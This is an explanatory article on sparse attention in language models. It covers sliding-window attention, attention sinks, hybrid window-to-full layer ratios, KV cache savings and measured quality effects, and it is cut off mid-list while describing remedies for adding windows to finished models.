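# Sparse attention in language models: how DeepSeek Sparse Attention and sliding windows work, what they save, and whether they change model quality

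## What does attention do, and why does it get expensive on long texts?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. With full, or dense, attention, the model can use information from every earlier token. This makes it slow and expensive to run on long texts. Sparse attention reduces the computation by using only some of the earlier tokens. Sliding-window attention uses a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a small scoring network to select earlier tokens.

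A model's context window is the most tokens it can process at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models with windows from 200,000 tokens to about a million. For comparison, *The Lord of the Rings* is about 640,000 tokens long.

### A single attention step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design most current language models build on. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information across tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The attention step consists of several heads, which perform the same operation in parallel with different learned weights. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta used as the worked example below, has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

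Within a head, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may read: multiply matching entries, then add. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

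Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps the softmax out of the extreme range where training signals vanish. A text generator also needs causal order, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

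For example, in a text of three tokens and a head with d = 4, the third token might have the query (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys of the three tokens might be (1, 1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The query's dot products with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing them by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the output is (7.63, 1.88), most of it from the first token.

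Leaving out the second token changes the output only slightly, to (8.39, 1.08), but leaving out the first changes it a lot, to (2.92, 5.61). A sparse method therefore has to keep the tokens with large weights and drop those with small ones, preferably without computing all the weights first, since that accounts for much of attention's computation.

### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode it generates the answer one token at a time.

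In prefill, the first token needs one score, the second needs two, and so on, so a prompt of length L needs L(L+1)/2 scores in every head of every layer. That is about half a million scores for 1,000 tokens and about 8.2 billion for 128,000 tokens, so a text 128 times as long takes roughly 16,000 times as much work. The feed-forward computation grows only in proportion to L, so attention takes a rising share of the total as the prompt gets longer. Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences, where the quadratic term hardly mattered, but they proposed restricting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens for very long inputs, which reduces the computation from order L² to order r × L.

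In decode there is only one new query per step. The head compares it with L keys and averages L values. The work for each generated token is therefore proportional to L rather than L², and the problem in decode is memory.

### The KV cache

Because of causal order, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a server can compute these once and store them in what is called the KV cache. Its size per token is 2 (a key and a value) × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per number. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Llama-3-70B, which has 8 key-value heads of 128 entries at two bytes each, needs 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 42 GB. The model's weights need another 140 GB, while an H100, a common Nvidia chip for this work, has 80 GB of fast memory.

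The chip must also read that cache again for each new token. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) compares the amount of arithmetic in attention with the amount of data read. In the original form of attention, the chip uses each two-byte number it fetches from the cache in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each cached key, which raises this to about 8 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it needs to fetch a byte. At the H100's peak rates, reading 42 GB takes about 12.5 milliseconds, while the attention arithmetic takes about a third of a millisecond. Any real server must spread the model over several chips, which shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio.

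Batching, the usual way to work around slow memory, does not reduce the amount of cache read for each user. A server that generates text for many users at once reads the model's weights once per step for the whole batch, but each user's cache is separate, as Singh points out. With four conversations of 128,000 tokens each, a step reads 168 GB of cache and 140 GB of weights, and the cache's share grows as more conversations are added.

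Generating a token costs more when the context is long. Belcak and colleagues measured the decoding throughput of three open models and converted it to cost using H100 rental prices. A token generated with a 256K context window cost 3.6 times as much as one generated with a 16K window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6, and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Users rarely notice because most providers charge the same price per token at any context length.

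### Storing fewer bytes per token

Well before DSA, developers shrank the cache by storing less for each token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. In his translation model, the decoder's time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the translation score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each small group of heads shares a set. They converted a trained model to each design with a little further training. The original averaged 47.2 across their tasks at 1.51 seconds per sample, the multi-query version 46.6 at 0.24 seconds, and the version with eight groups 47.1 at 0.28 seconds. Llama-3-70B uses grouped-query attention, with 8 key-value heads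 for 64 query heads.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token, called the latent, and caches only the latent and a small key that carries position. In DeepSeek-V3 these have 512 and 64 entries, which together take 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. Separate keys and values for all 128 heads would take 65,536 bytes, 57 times as much, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). During decoding, each head compares its query directly with the latents and then averages the same latents as values, so the model never unpacks them into separate keys and values. Over the whole model, the cache takes 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B with grouped-query attention, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues,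 2025).

All of this is still full attention. Every token can attend to every earlier token, and the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### How sparse methods differ

Sparse attention cuts the number of tokens instead. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many methods by their design, and three design choices matter most for what follows.

The pattern of tokens to read can be fixed in advance or depend on the text. A fixed pattern requires no computation to choose, but it doesn't adapt to the content. A pattern that depends on content needs a way to estimate which tokens matter with little computation, either a hand-made rule or, as in DSA, a scoring network trained for the purpose.

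A method can also select single tokens or whole blocks of neighbouring tokens. Selecting single tokens is more precise, because a block chosen for one useful token also includes the unneeded tokens around it. But chips fetch adjacent data faster than scattered data, so blocks are faster to load.

Developers can train a model with sparse attention or impose it on a finished model that learned with full attention. Imposing it takes far less compute, but *InfLLM-V2* (2025) notes that such methods often cannot skip very much before quality drops severely, which limits the speed-up. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) takes a middle course by leaving the finished model unchanged and training a selector for it.

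Reading less and storing less are separate savings that are often confused. A method that permanently discards tokens shrinks the cache, but the model can't recover a discarded token if a later question depends on it. A method that selects tokens afresh at every step must keep them all, because any token might rank highly for some future query. Singh writes that such selection saves memory traffic but "offers no capacity relief". A sliding window saves storage only if the server deletes old tokens rather than just masking them, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out.

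The table places DSA and sliding windows beside three methods that researchers built for finished models.

| Method | Pattern | Unit | Training | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | fixed | run of recent tokens | usually built in | shrinks, if the server deletes old entries |
| StreamingLLM | fixed | first few tokens plus a recent run | imposed | shrinks |
| SnapKV | by content, hand-made rule | single tokens | imposed | shrinks |
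| Quest | by content, hand-made rule | blocks | imposed | stays whole |
| DSA | by content, trained scorer | single tokens | continued training | stays whole |

Linear attention instead compresses the whole history into a state of fixed size, as *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes, so there is no growing list of tokens to select from.

### How researchers measure the loss

Perplexity is the easiest measure of quality to compute. To calculate it, we average the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiate the result. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better.

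Perplexity can miss serious damage from sparse attention because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) examined 10,000 long government documents and found that a reference model predicted 1.42 percent of tokens easily with the full text but much worse with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. If a sparse model gave each of those tokens a tenth of its former probability and predicted everything else as before, its perplexity would rise only from 10 to about 10.3. A variant called LongPPL averages over only the tokens that depend on distant text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary perplexity on long texts tracks performance on long tasks poorly, while LongPPL tracks it well.

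Task scores are more direct. A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks for the fact in it. Leading models now score almost perfectly, according to *SCOUT* (2026), so passing shows little. RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks from Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), includes harder tests. One scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text and asks for every variable with that value. This is a multi-hop task because it requires linking several facts from different parts of the text. Others ask for the most common words, which depend on the whole input. Nearly all of the 17 models tested in 2024 scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but only half performed satisfactorily on RULER at 32,000 tokens, a length all of them were advertised to handle.

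Changing only the wording of a request can change how difficult it is. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked recent frontier models to find a run of words that met certain conditions, and then to find all such runs. The text contained exactly one in both cases, but most models were much less accurate on the second request, which requires ruling out every other run.

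Reasoning benchmarks come closer to real use. AA-LCR, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions, each requiring reasoning across a set of documents that total about 100,000 tokens. Contest mathematics can also test how a model handles long texts. The prompts are short, but the model may write a very long chain of reasoning and must then read its own earlier steps.

Comparing two models' scores can isolate the effect of attention only if the models have the same data, size and later training. Shazeer made such a comparison at small scale. Multi-query attention has fewer weights, so he widened the feed-forward layers until both models had 211 million, and trained both for the same number of steps. Such controls are rare at full scale. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, comes fairly close by comparing an experimental DSA model with its full-attention predecessor. DSA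 was the only change in architecture, and both models had the same recipe for later training. But the DSA model also went through continued training on about 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small loss or added a small gain. Comparisons between models from different companies are weaker still, since their data and training differ as well as their attention.

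## How does sliding-window attention work?

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens, including itself. Token t attends to tokens t − w + 1 to t. With w = 4, token 10 attends to tokens 7 to 10, and token 11 attends to tokens 8 to 11. The model masks the scores of all other tokens, as it does to enforce causal order.

With a window of w tokens, a prompt of L tokens needs about L × w scores in each head, instead of about L²/2. For 128,000 tokens and a window of 1,024, that is 131 million scores instead of 8.2 billion, and doubling the prompt only doubles the work. The software must skip the masked scores, because computing them and then discarding them would take as much computation as full attention. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, adapted two existing attention libraries to do this. Their model has a window of 4,096 tokens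 in all 32 layers. On a text of 16,000 tokens, full attention computes a little over twice as many scores as sliding-window attention with that window, and they measured a twofold speed-up.

The window also limits the size of the KV cache. Once a token has left the window, no later token attends to it in that layer, so the server can delete its key and value. Mistral 7B does this with a rolling buffer of w slots per layer. The key and value for token i go into slot i mod w, where they overwrite those from w positions earlier.

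*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) tested Mistral 7B on a small Nvidia chip with 16 GB of memory. The cache grew to 512 MiB at about 4,096 tokens and stayed there up to 64,000. From 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, generating each token took a steady 82 milliseconds. In Qwen2.5-7B, a full-attention model of similar size, that time rose from 56 to 185 milliseconds, although about half of the increase came from software that copied the whole cache at every step.

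### How far information travels through the layers

A token outside the window can still have an indirect influence. With w = 4, the first layer mixes information from token 5 into the vector of token 8. In the second layer, token 11 reads the vector of token 8 and so gets information from token 5, which it cannot read directly. Each further layer extends the reach by up to w − 1 tokens, so n layers can reach back n(w − 1) tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) derive this formula in *Thinking Outside the Box*. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, so it can reach back 32 × 4,095, or about 131,000 tokens.

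This is the maximum distance over which one token can influence another, but in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the useful reach is only a small multiple of w, however many layers the model has. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through the steps. Each Transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds the attention output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Xiao's simplified model treats the new vector as a weighted average, with a share α from the old vector and 1 − α from an even average over the window. The post puts α at 0.9 to 0.99. Information from d tokens back needs at least d/w hops between tokens, and each hop multiplies its strength by 1 − α. If α is 0.9, two hops reduce the strength to 1 percent, which gives a useful reach of about two windows. If α is 0.95, the reach is about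 one and a half windows.

Adding layers still extends the reach, because the hops can take place in any layer and a deeper model offers many more routes than the single one traced in the calculation. In the same simplified model with α = 0.9, information makes 3.2 hops on average over 32 layers. Each hop covers half a window on average, so the average distance is about 1.6 windows. That distance grows with depth, but it is only a twentieth of the theoretical 32 windows. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes the effective reach as growing much more slowly than layers times window, with a bias toward recent tokens.

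Trained attention heads don't average evenly over their window, so the question needs experiments. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit key in filler text and asked Mistral 7B for it at the end. The model succeeded in all 72 trials where the key was at most 4,089 tokens from the end of the prompt, and failed in all 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens from the end. When they turned the window off without changing the weights, the model found the key every time in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the window had caused the failures.

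DeLise and Cromelin found that some information does outlast the window. They limited the caches of five models to 512 tokens, placed a secret code in the text, and checked which of four candidate codes the model considered most probable at the end. Guessing would score 25 percent. When the code had just left the cache, Mistral 7B was still right 97 percent of the time, while two smaller Qwen models scored 32 and 47 percent. In a harder version, the code was 32 to 256 tokens past the edge of the cache, and an earlier instruction described how to recognise it. Mistral then averaged 54 percent if the instruction came less than a window before the code, and 40 percent if it came earlier. A model can pick the right code out of four with only partial information about it, whereas Kannekanti and colleagues asked for an exact copy of five digits, which probably explains why their results look so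 much worse.

A full layer avoids the problem because it can attend to any earlier token directly. Nearly all current sliding-window models are therefore hybrids, in which full layers alternate with one or more window layers. The window layers above a full layer also benefit, since the vectors they receive already contain information from far back. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer is a full layer and another follows every three window layers, so every window layer receives vectors that draw on the whole preceding text. Mistral instead removed the sliding window entirely in version 0.2 of its model, which has a context window of 32,000 tokens.

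Windows do have one advantage on very long texts. Mistral 7B was designed for 8,192 tokens. When Kannekanti and colleagues ran it on 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with the window off, it produced only repetitive nonsense. With the window on, it still found keys close to the question. A likely reason is that a window layer never compares tokens more than w − 1 positions apart, so a longer text adds no unfamiliar distances. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a similar idea. Only its window layers encode token positions directly, and its full layers rely on the positional information that the window layers pass on. This makes the model easier to extend to longer texts.

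### Attention sinks

Imposing a window on a model trained with full attention can break it. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity was 5,158 when the cache kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so they helped because of their position rather than their content.

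The cause is the softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one. Often no token is relevant to a head, but the head still has to distribute its full weight among them. During training, models learn to put this weight on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks.

For example, suppose a head gives the first token a score of 4 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. The first token gets a weight of 0.95, and the others get 0.017 each. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the vector, as it should when the other tokens are irrelevant. Once the first token leaves the window, the other three get weights of 0.33 each. The head now adds 19 times as much of each irrelevant token's value, and similar errors occur throughout the model.

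Xiao and colleagues' fix, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. Fewer may not be enough. On a longer sample of books, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no first tokens, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Some models depend much less on the first tokens. Without them, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90. With StreamingLLM, several models ran stably on texts of up to four million tokens, though they could not recall anything the server had deleted. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the same failure and gives the same solution, which reserves four of the w places for the first tokens.

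Developers who train a new model can remove the dependence on first tokens instead. An early proposal added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights could sum to less than one. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a small model of 160 million parameters, but the model still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 when they deleted all of them and 19.90 when they kept one. A special token placed at the start of every training text worked better. With that token and the latest 1,023 in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, and keeping more first tokens brought no improvement.

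OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version that needs no extra token. Each head learns a single number s, the sink value, which enters the softmax as if it were one more score:

weight of token j = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

Here aⱼ is the score of token j, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can read. In the example above, a sink value of s = 4 gives the three irrelevant tokens a weight of 0.017 each, even without the first token. The remaining 0.95 goes to no token. Since s is one of the model's parameters, it can't drop out of the window.

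Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tests the sink value directly by comparing versions of a model trained with 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 54.9 without sink values and 58.3 with them. A version with only full-attention layers scored 57.3.

### How much a hybrid model stores

The savings of a hybrid model depend mainly on how many full layers it keeps. Consider a model with 48 layers, a text of 131,072 tokens, and five window layers of 1,024 tokens for each full layer. That makes 8 full layers and 40 window layers, the layout of the 12B model in Google's Gemma 4 family. If a token-slot is the storage for one token's keys and values in one layer, then:

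- With full attention in every layer, the cache needs 48 × 131,072 = 6,291,456 token-slots.
- In the hybrid, the full layers need 8 × 131,072 = 1,048,576 and the window layers 40 × 1,024 = 40,960, for a total of 1,089,536.

The hybrid therefore stores 17.3 percent as much. The 8 full layers account for 96 percent of that. Shrinking the window from 1,024 to 128 tokens would only reduce the total to 16.7 percent, and no window can bring it below 8/48, or one sixth. To save more, the developers would have to remove full layers or store less in each.

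The window size matters more for short texts. At 8,192 tokens, the same hybrid stores 27 percent as much as full attention, and the window layers account for more than a third of that storage. Computation during prefill also can't fall below one sixth of full attention's, because the full layers still compare every token with all earlier ones. At 131,072 tokens, the hybrid computes 18 percent as many scores as full attention, but its total work still grows with the square of the length.

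Token-slots can take different amounts of memory, because developers often give window layers and full layers different heads. In MiMo-V2-Flash, a window layer has 8 key-value heads and a full layer has 4, so a slot in a window layer takes twice the memory. This adds little to the total because each window layer holds only 128 tokens. InfiX-V1's developers also gave its window layers, but not its full layers, more and larger heads to recover lost quality.

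The full-attention layers are the better place to save memory. In the larger Gemma 4 models, these layers use the same vectors as both keys and values. This and a change in how the layers encode position reduce their cache by 37.5 percent, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

### Window sizes and layer ratios since 2020

*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) used windows to process long documents with an amount of computation proportional to their length. It also used full attention for a few tokens, chosen to suit the task. GPT-3, from the same year, alternated layers that use windows with layers that use full attention. Mistral 7B used only windows in 2023, but later designs combined them with full attention again.

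Google's Gemma models have shifted toward more window layers and shorter windows. Gemma 2 had one window layer for each full layer, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 had five window layers per full layer and cut the window to 1,024 tokens. Gemma 4 keeps the five-to-one ratio except in its smallest model, which has four to one. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists windows of 512 tokens for the two smallest models and 1,024 for the 12B and 31B models, and the last layer is always a full layer.

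| Model | Year | Window in tokens | Window layers : full layers | Share of full layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2023 | 4,096 | 32 : 0 | none |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 4,096 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 1,024 | 5 : 1 | about 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 18 : 18 | 50% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 128 | 39 : 9 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 1,024 | 50 : 10 | 17% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2026 | 2,048 | 39 : 13 | 25% |
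| ZGCM-1 | 2026 | 128 | 27 : 5 | 16% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 128 | 60 : 10 | 14% |

The last column also gives the minimum cache size, measured in token-slots. By this measure, gpt-oss is among the least sparse models in the table despite its tiny window, because half its layers use full attention.

Developers' stated ratios can be slightly off. Xiaomi reports five window layers per full layer for MiMo-V2-Flash, and a nearly sixfold reduction in cache and attention computation. But it also added a full layer at the start to stabilise training, which brings the total to 9 full layers out of 48, so the number of token-slots can fall by a factor of 5.3 at most. *ZGCM-1* (2026) has slightly more window layers than its ratio implies, because two extra ones follow its last full layer.

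In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the larger Pro model has six window layers per full layer, and the Flash model keeps the earlier 39 window layers and 9 full layers. Both keep the 128-token window, which Xiaomi had chosen over a 512-token one because its test models did better with it on long texts. Xiaomi tentatively suggests that a very short window leaves all long-range work to the full layers, while a longer one makes the roles of the two kinds of layer less distinct.

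## How much quality does a sliding window cost?

The loss in quality depends mostly on whether the model was trained with the window. Hybrid models trained with windows from the start do about as well as full-attention models on short texts and have mixed results on long ones. A model trained with full attention loses nearly all its ability on long texts if a developer switches on a window without other changes, but a combination of remedies can restore much of it.

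### Hybrids trained with windows from the start

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the tests behind Gemma's shift toward more window layers and shorter windows. The developers trained text-only models with different ratios of window layers to full layers. Perplexity hardly changed, even with seven window layers per full layer. In two designs with 2 billion parameters, they could also shorten the window a great deal without raising perplexity. At 32,000 tokens, the KV cache of a 2B model with only full layers added 60 percent to the memory used by the weights, compared with less than 15 percent for a model with three window layers per full layer and a window of 1,024 tokens.

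But these tests measured only perplexity, which can stay almost the same when a model becomes much worse at retrieval.

In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. One had 16 full-attention layers. Another had 3 full-attention layers and 13 sliding-window layers, which attended to the latest 512 tokens and to 64 sink tokens at the start of the text. The hybrid model had slightly lower perplexity (15.5 against 15.6) and a slightly higher average score on short tasks (52.7 against 52.0).

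The hybrid did worse on tasks that required finding information in a text. Bae and colleagues trained it on 71 billion tokens, so that both models used the same amount of computation, and then fine-tuned both on each task. The full-attention model scored 20.6 at summarising government reports, and the hybrid scored 18.9. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, the full-attention model scored 54.7 and the hybrid 48.6. The two were level on trivia questions. In a needle test, the hybrid had trouble finding needles outside both its window and the sink tokens.

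A larger experiment from Apple found smaller losses in quality. In *RATTENTION*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The hybrid models had three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer.

| Test | Full attention | Window 2,048 | Window 1,024 | Window 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine short tests | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
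| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 28.0 |

The average over the nine short tests is the same in every column, but full attention has the best score on both MMLU and GSM8K. Some of the difference on GSM8K must be chance, since the 2,048-token window scored lower than the 1,024-token one. Wang and colleagues also built a version that summarises the tokens outside the window with linear attention. This version, with a 512-token window, scored 33.7 on GSM8K, nearly matching full attention, but only 55.6 on MMLU.

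### Does the gap close with more training?

These results come from models at a single point in their training. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, followed the gap as training went on. They compared a full-attention model with six hybrids, each of which alternated full layers with a cheaper kind of layer. Three hybrids used windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The other three used recurrent layers, which keep a state of fixed size, as linear attention does. The researchers trained every design at four sizes, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and fitted this formula to each design's results:

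L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other four values are constants fitted to each design. As D grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, so the loss for a design with N parameters settles at the value of the first term.

Qiao and colleagues fitted the formula separately to ordinary loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and to the logarithm of LongPPL, which covers only the tokens that depend on distant text. The curves for ordinary loss nearly coincided. On LongPPL, the designs differed widely early in training, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst. With more training, all the hybrids approached full attention, so the choice of efficient layer mainly affected how soon the model learned to use distant text.

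To find out why the hybrids converge, they limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens in the trained models. Limiting the full layers made LongPPL much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it. They also hid a needle in a text and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the model's vectors after each layer. Its accuracy rose almost only at full layers. So the full layers do nearly all the long-range retrieval, even when the other layers are recurrent and could in principle carry information over any distance. All the hybrids have the same kind of full layer, so it makes sense that they perform similarly.

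This may explain part of the loss that Bae and colleagues found. They trained their window hybrid on only about 73 tokens per parameter, fewer than any model in the main comparison by Qiao and colleagues, so its full layers may not have finished learning to retrieve. It also had only three full layers. When Qiao and colleagues went from one window layer per full layer to three, LongPPL got worse in the smallest models, but the gap closed as the models grew. They suggest that a small model with this ratio has too few full layers. But a hybrid that Bae and colleagues trained with only 2 full layers and 11 recurrent ones reliably found needles in texts up to about 1.5 times as long as those it had trained on, so having few full layers doesn't by itself explain the window hybrid's failure.

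Commercial models train long enough that early differences should matter less. Google trained the 27B version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, or about 520 per parameter. But Qiao and colleagues only trained models of up to 0.66 billion parameters, and a sliding-window hybrid from the Chinese developer MiniMax failed at a much larger scale.

Their benchmark scores after 100 billion training tokens are also mixed. On RULER at 16,000 tokens, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 35.3 against 25.1 for full attention at the smaller of two model sizes, but 46.1 against 47.2 at the larger. After further training on longer texts, the larger hybrid scored 41.9 at 32,000 tokens, against 43.9 for full attention.

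Removing the position encoding from the larger hybrid's full-attention layers, as Meta did in Muse Glimmer, raised its RULER scores above the full-attention model's, to 52.9 at 16,000 tokens and 47.0 at 32,000. Its average on short tasks stayed at 41.3, against 40.5 for full attention. So a hybrid can outperform a full-attention model on long texts, at least at this size.

### Why a shorter window can improve long-range memory

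A longer window can make a hybrid model worse at retrieving information from long texts, as Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) found in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*. They trained hybrids with 1.4 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, alternating window layers with recurrent layers called xLSTM. Averaged over RULER's needle tests and several text lengths, the hybrid with a 128-token window scored roughly 34 percent, compared with 18 percent for the one with a 2,048-token window. On the simplest needle tests at 131,000 tokens, hybrids with short windows found about 30 percent of the needles, while the one with the 2,048-token window found almost none.

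Their explanation is that a long window removes the need to learn long-range memory. Most of the information that helps predict the next token lies within the last 2,048 tokens, and a window layer reads it more precisely than a recurrent layer can, so the recurrent layers learn little long-range memory. With a 128-token window, much of the useful information lies outside the window, and the model has to learn to carry it through the recurrent layers. The needle tests support this explanation. A model with only 2,048-token window layers did about as well on them as the hybrid with that window, so the recurrent layers were contributing very little.

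When Cabannes and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers with full-attention layers, longer windows again lowered needle accuracy. Qiao and colleagues call this effect "Large-Window Laziness" and looked for its cause during training. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in tokens at different distances back. The response fell with distance and levelled off at about 2,048 tokens, so a window of that size covers most of the useful signal, while a window under 512 leaves a substantial part of it to the full layers. They also found that the attention heads that fetch specific facts from far back took longer to learn to focus on the right token in the hybrid with the 2,048-token window. This supports Xiaomi's tentative explanation for its better results with very short windows.

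Very short windows do lower scores on short tasks. The recurrent hybrids averaged 39.8 with a 128-token window and between 40.5 and 40.9 with longer windows. Even a short exam question with its answer options is often longer than 128 tokens.

Cabannes and colleagues avoided this trade-off by varying the window during training. When training a model with 7 billion parameters, they gave each batch of text a 75 percent chance of using a 128-token window and otherwise used a 2,048-token window. They used only the longer window for the last tenth of training and for the tests.

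| Training window (7B model) | Needle tests | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 34.8 | 48.8 |
| 2,048 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Varied | 37.9 | 49.5 |

The varied window gave the best result on both measures. But the short window's advantage on the needle tests did not carry over to BABILong, which hides the facts needed for small reasoning problems inside books. There, the 1.4B hybrid scored 4.7 with the short window, 7.3 with the long one and 9.4 with the varied one. The harm from long windows may also be temporary, because Qiao and colleagues found that the differences between windows shrink with further training. The 7B models trained on only 21 tokens per parameter, compared with about 107 for the 1.4B models.

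### Switching on a window in a finished model

Most existing models were trained with full attention, and retraining them is expensive, so developers would like to add a sliding window after training. *SWAA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. The test was LongMemEval, a set of questions about details in long chat histories, which averaged about 24,000 tokens here. The model answered 73.0 percent of the questions correctly with full attention, 3.2 percent with a 2,048-token window in every layer, and 13.2 percent with an 8,192-token window.

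With a sliding window, the model loses its attention sinks and can no longer attend directly to distant text. Keeping the first few tokens, as StreamingLLM does, restores only the sinks.

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* shows how much still fails after that fix, although its main purpose is a different comparison. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, gave 11 trained models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters a window of 64 tokens, including four sink tokens, without further training. On six short tests, the models kept 99 percent of their original average score. QwQ-32B's six scores are identical with and without the window, which suggests that the window was not active, but leaving that model out barely changes the average. Many of these tests use questions of only a sentence or two, so a model can answer them from the last few dozen tokens.

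The same models failed when they had to write out a solution or read a long text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6 to 0.0 on GSM8K, and from 98.6 to 4.0 on a set of RULER tasks. A window of 512 tokens raised these scores only to 41.7 and 22.7. A high average on short tests is therefore almost no evidence that a model can work well with a window.

The researchers mainly compared an untrained 512-token window with methods that convert a finished model to linear attention, which usually takes between 20 million and 100 billion tokens of training. Two conversions of the same Qwen model scored 2.8 and 29.6 on GSM8K, and 5.0 and 10.9 on RULER. On all five models tested on long texts, the window had a better average score than the linear versions. The window is the better choice if memory must stay fixed and there is no budget for training, but both approaches were far behind full attention. The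 researchers did not test hybrids that keep some full-attention layers.

Yu and colleagues did, as part of a set of four remedies:

- **Keep the first tokens.** Every token can still attend to the first 10 or more tokens of the text.
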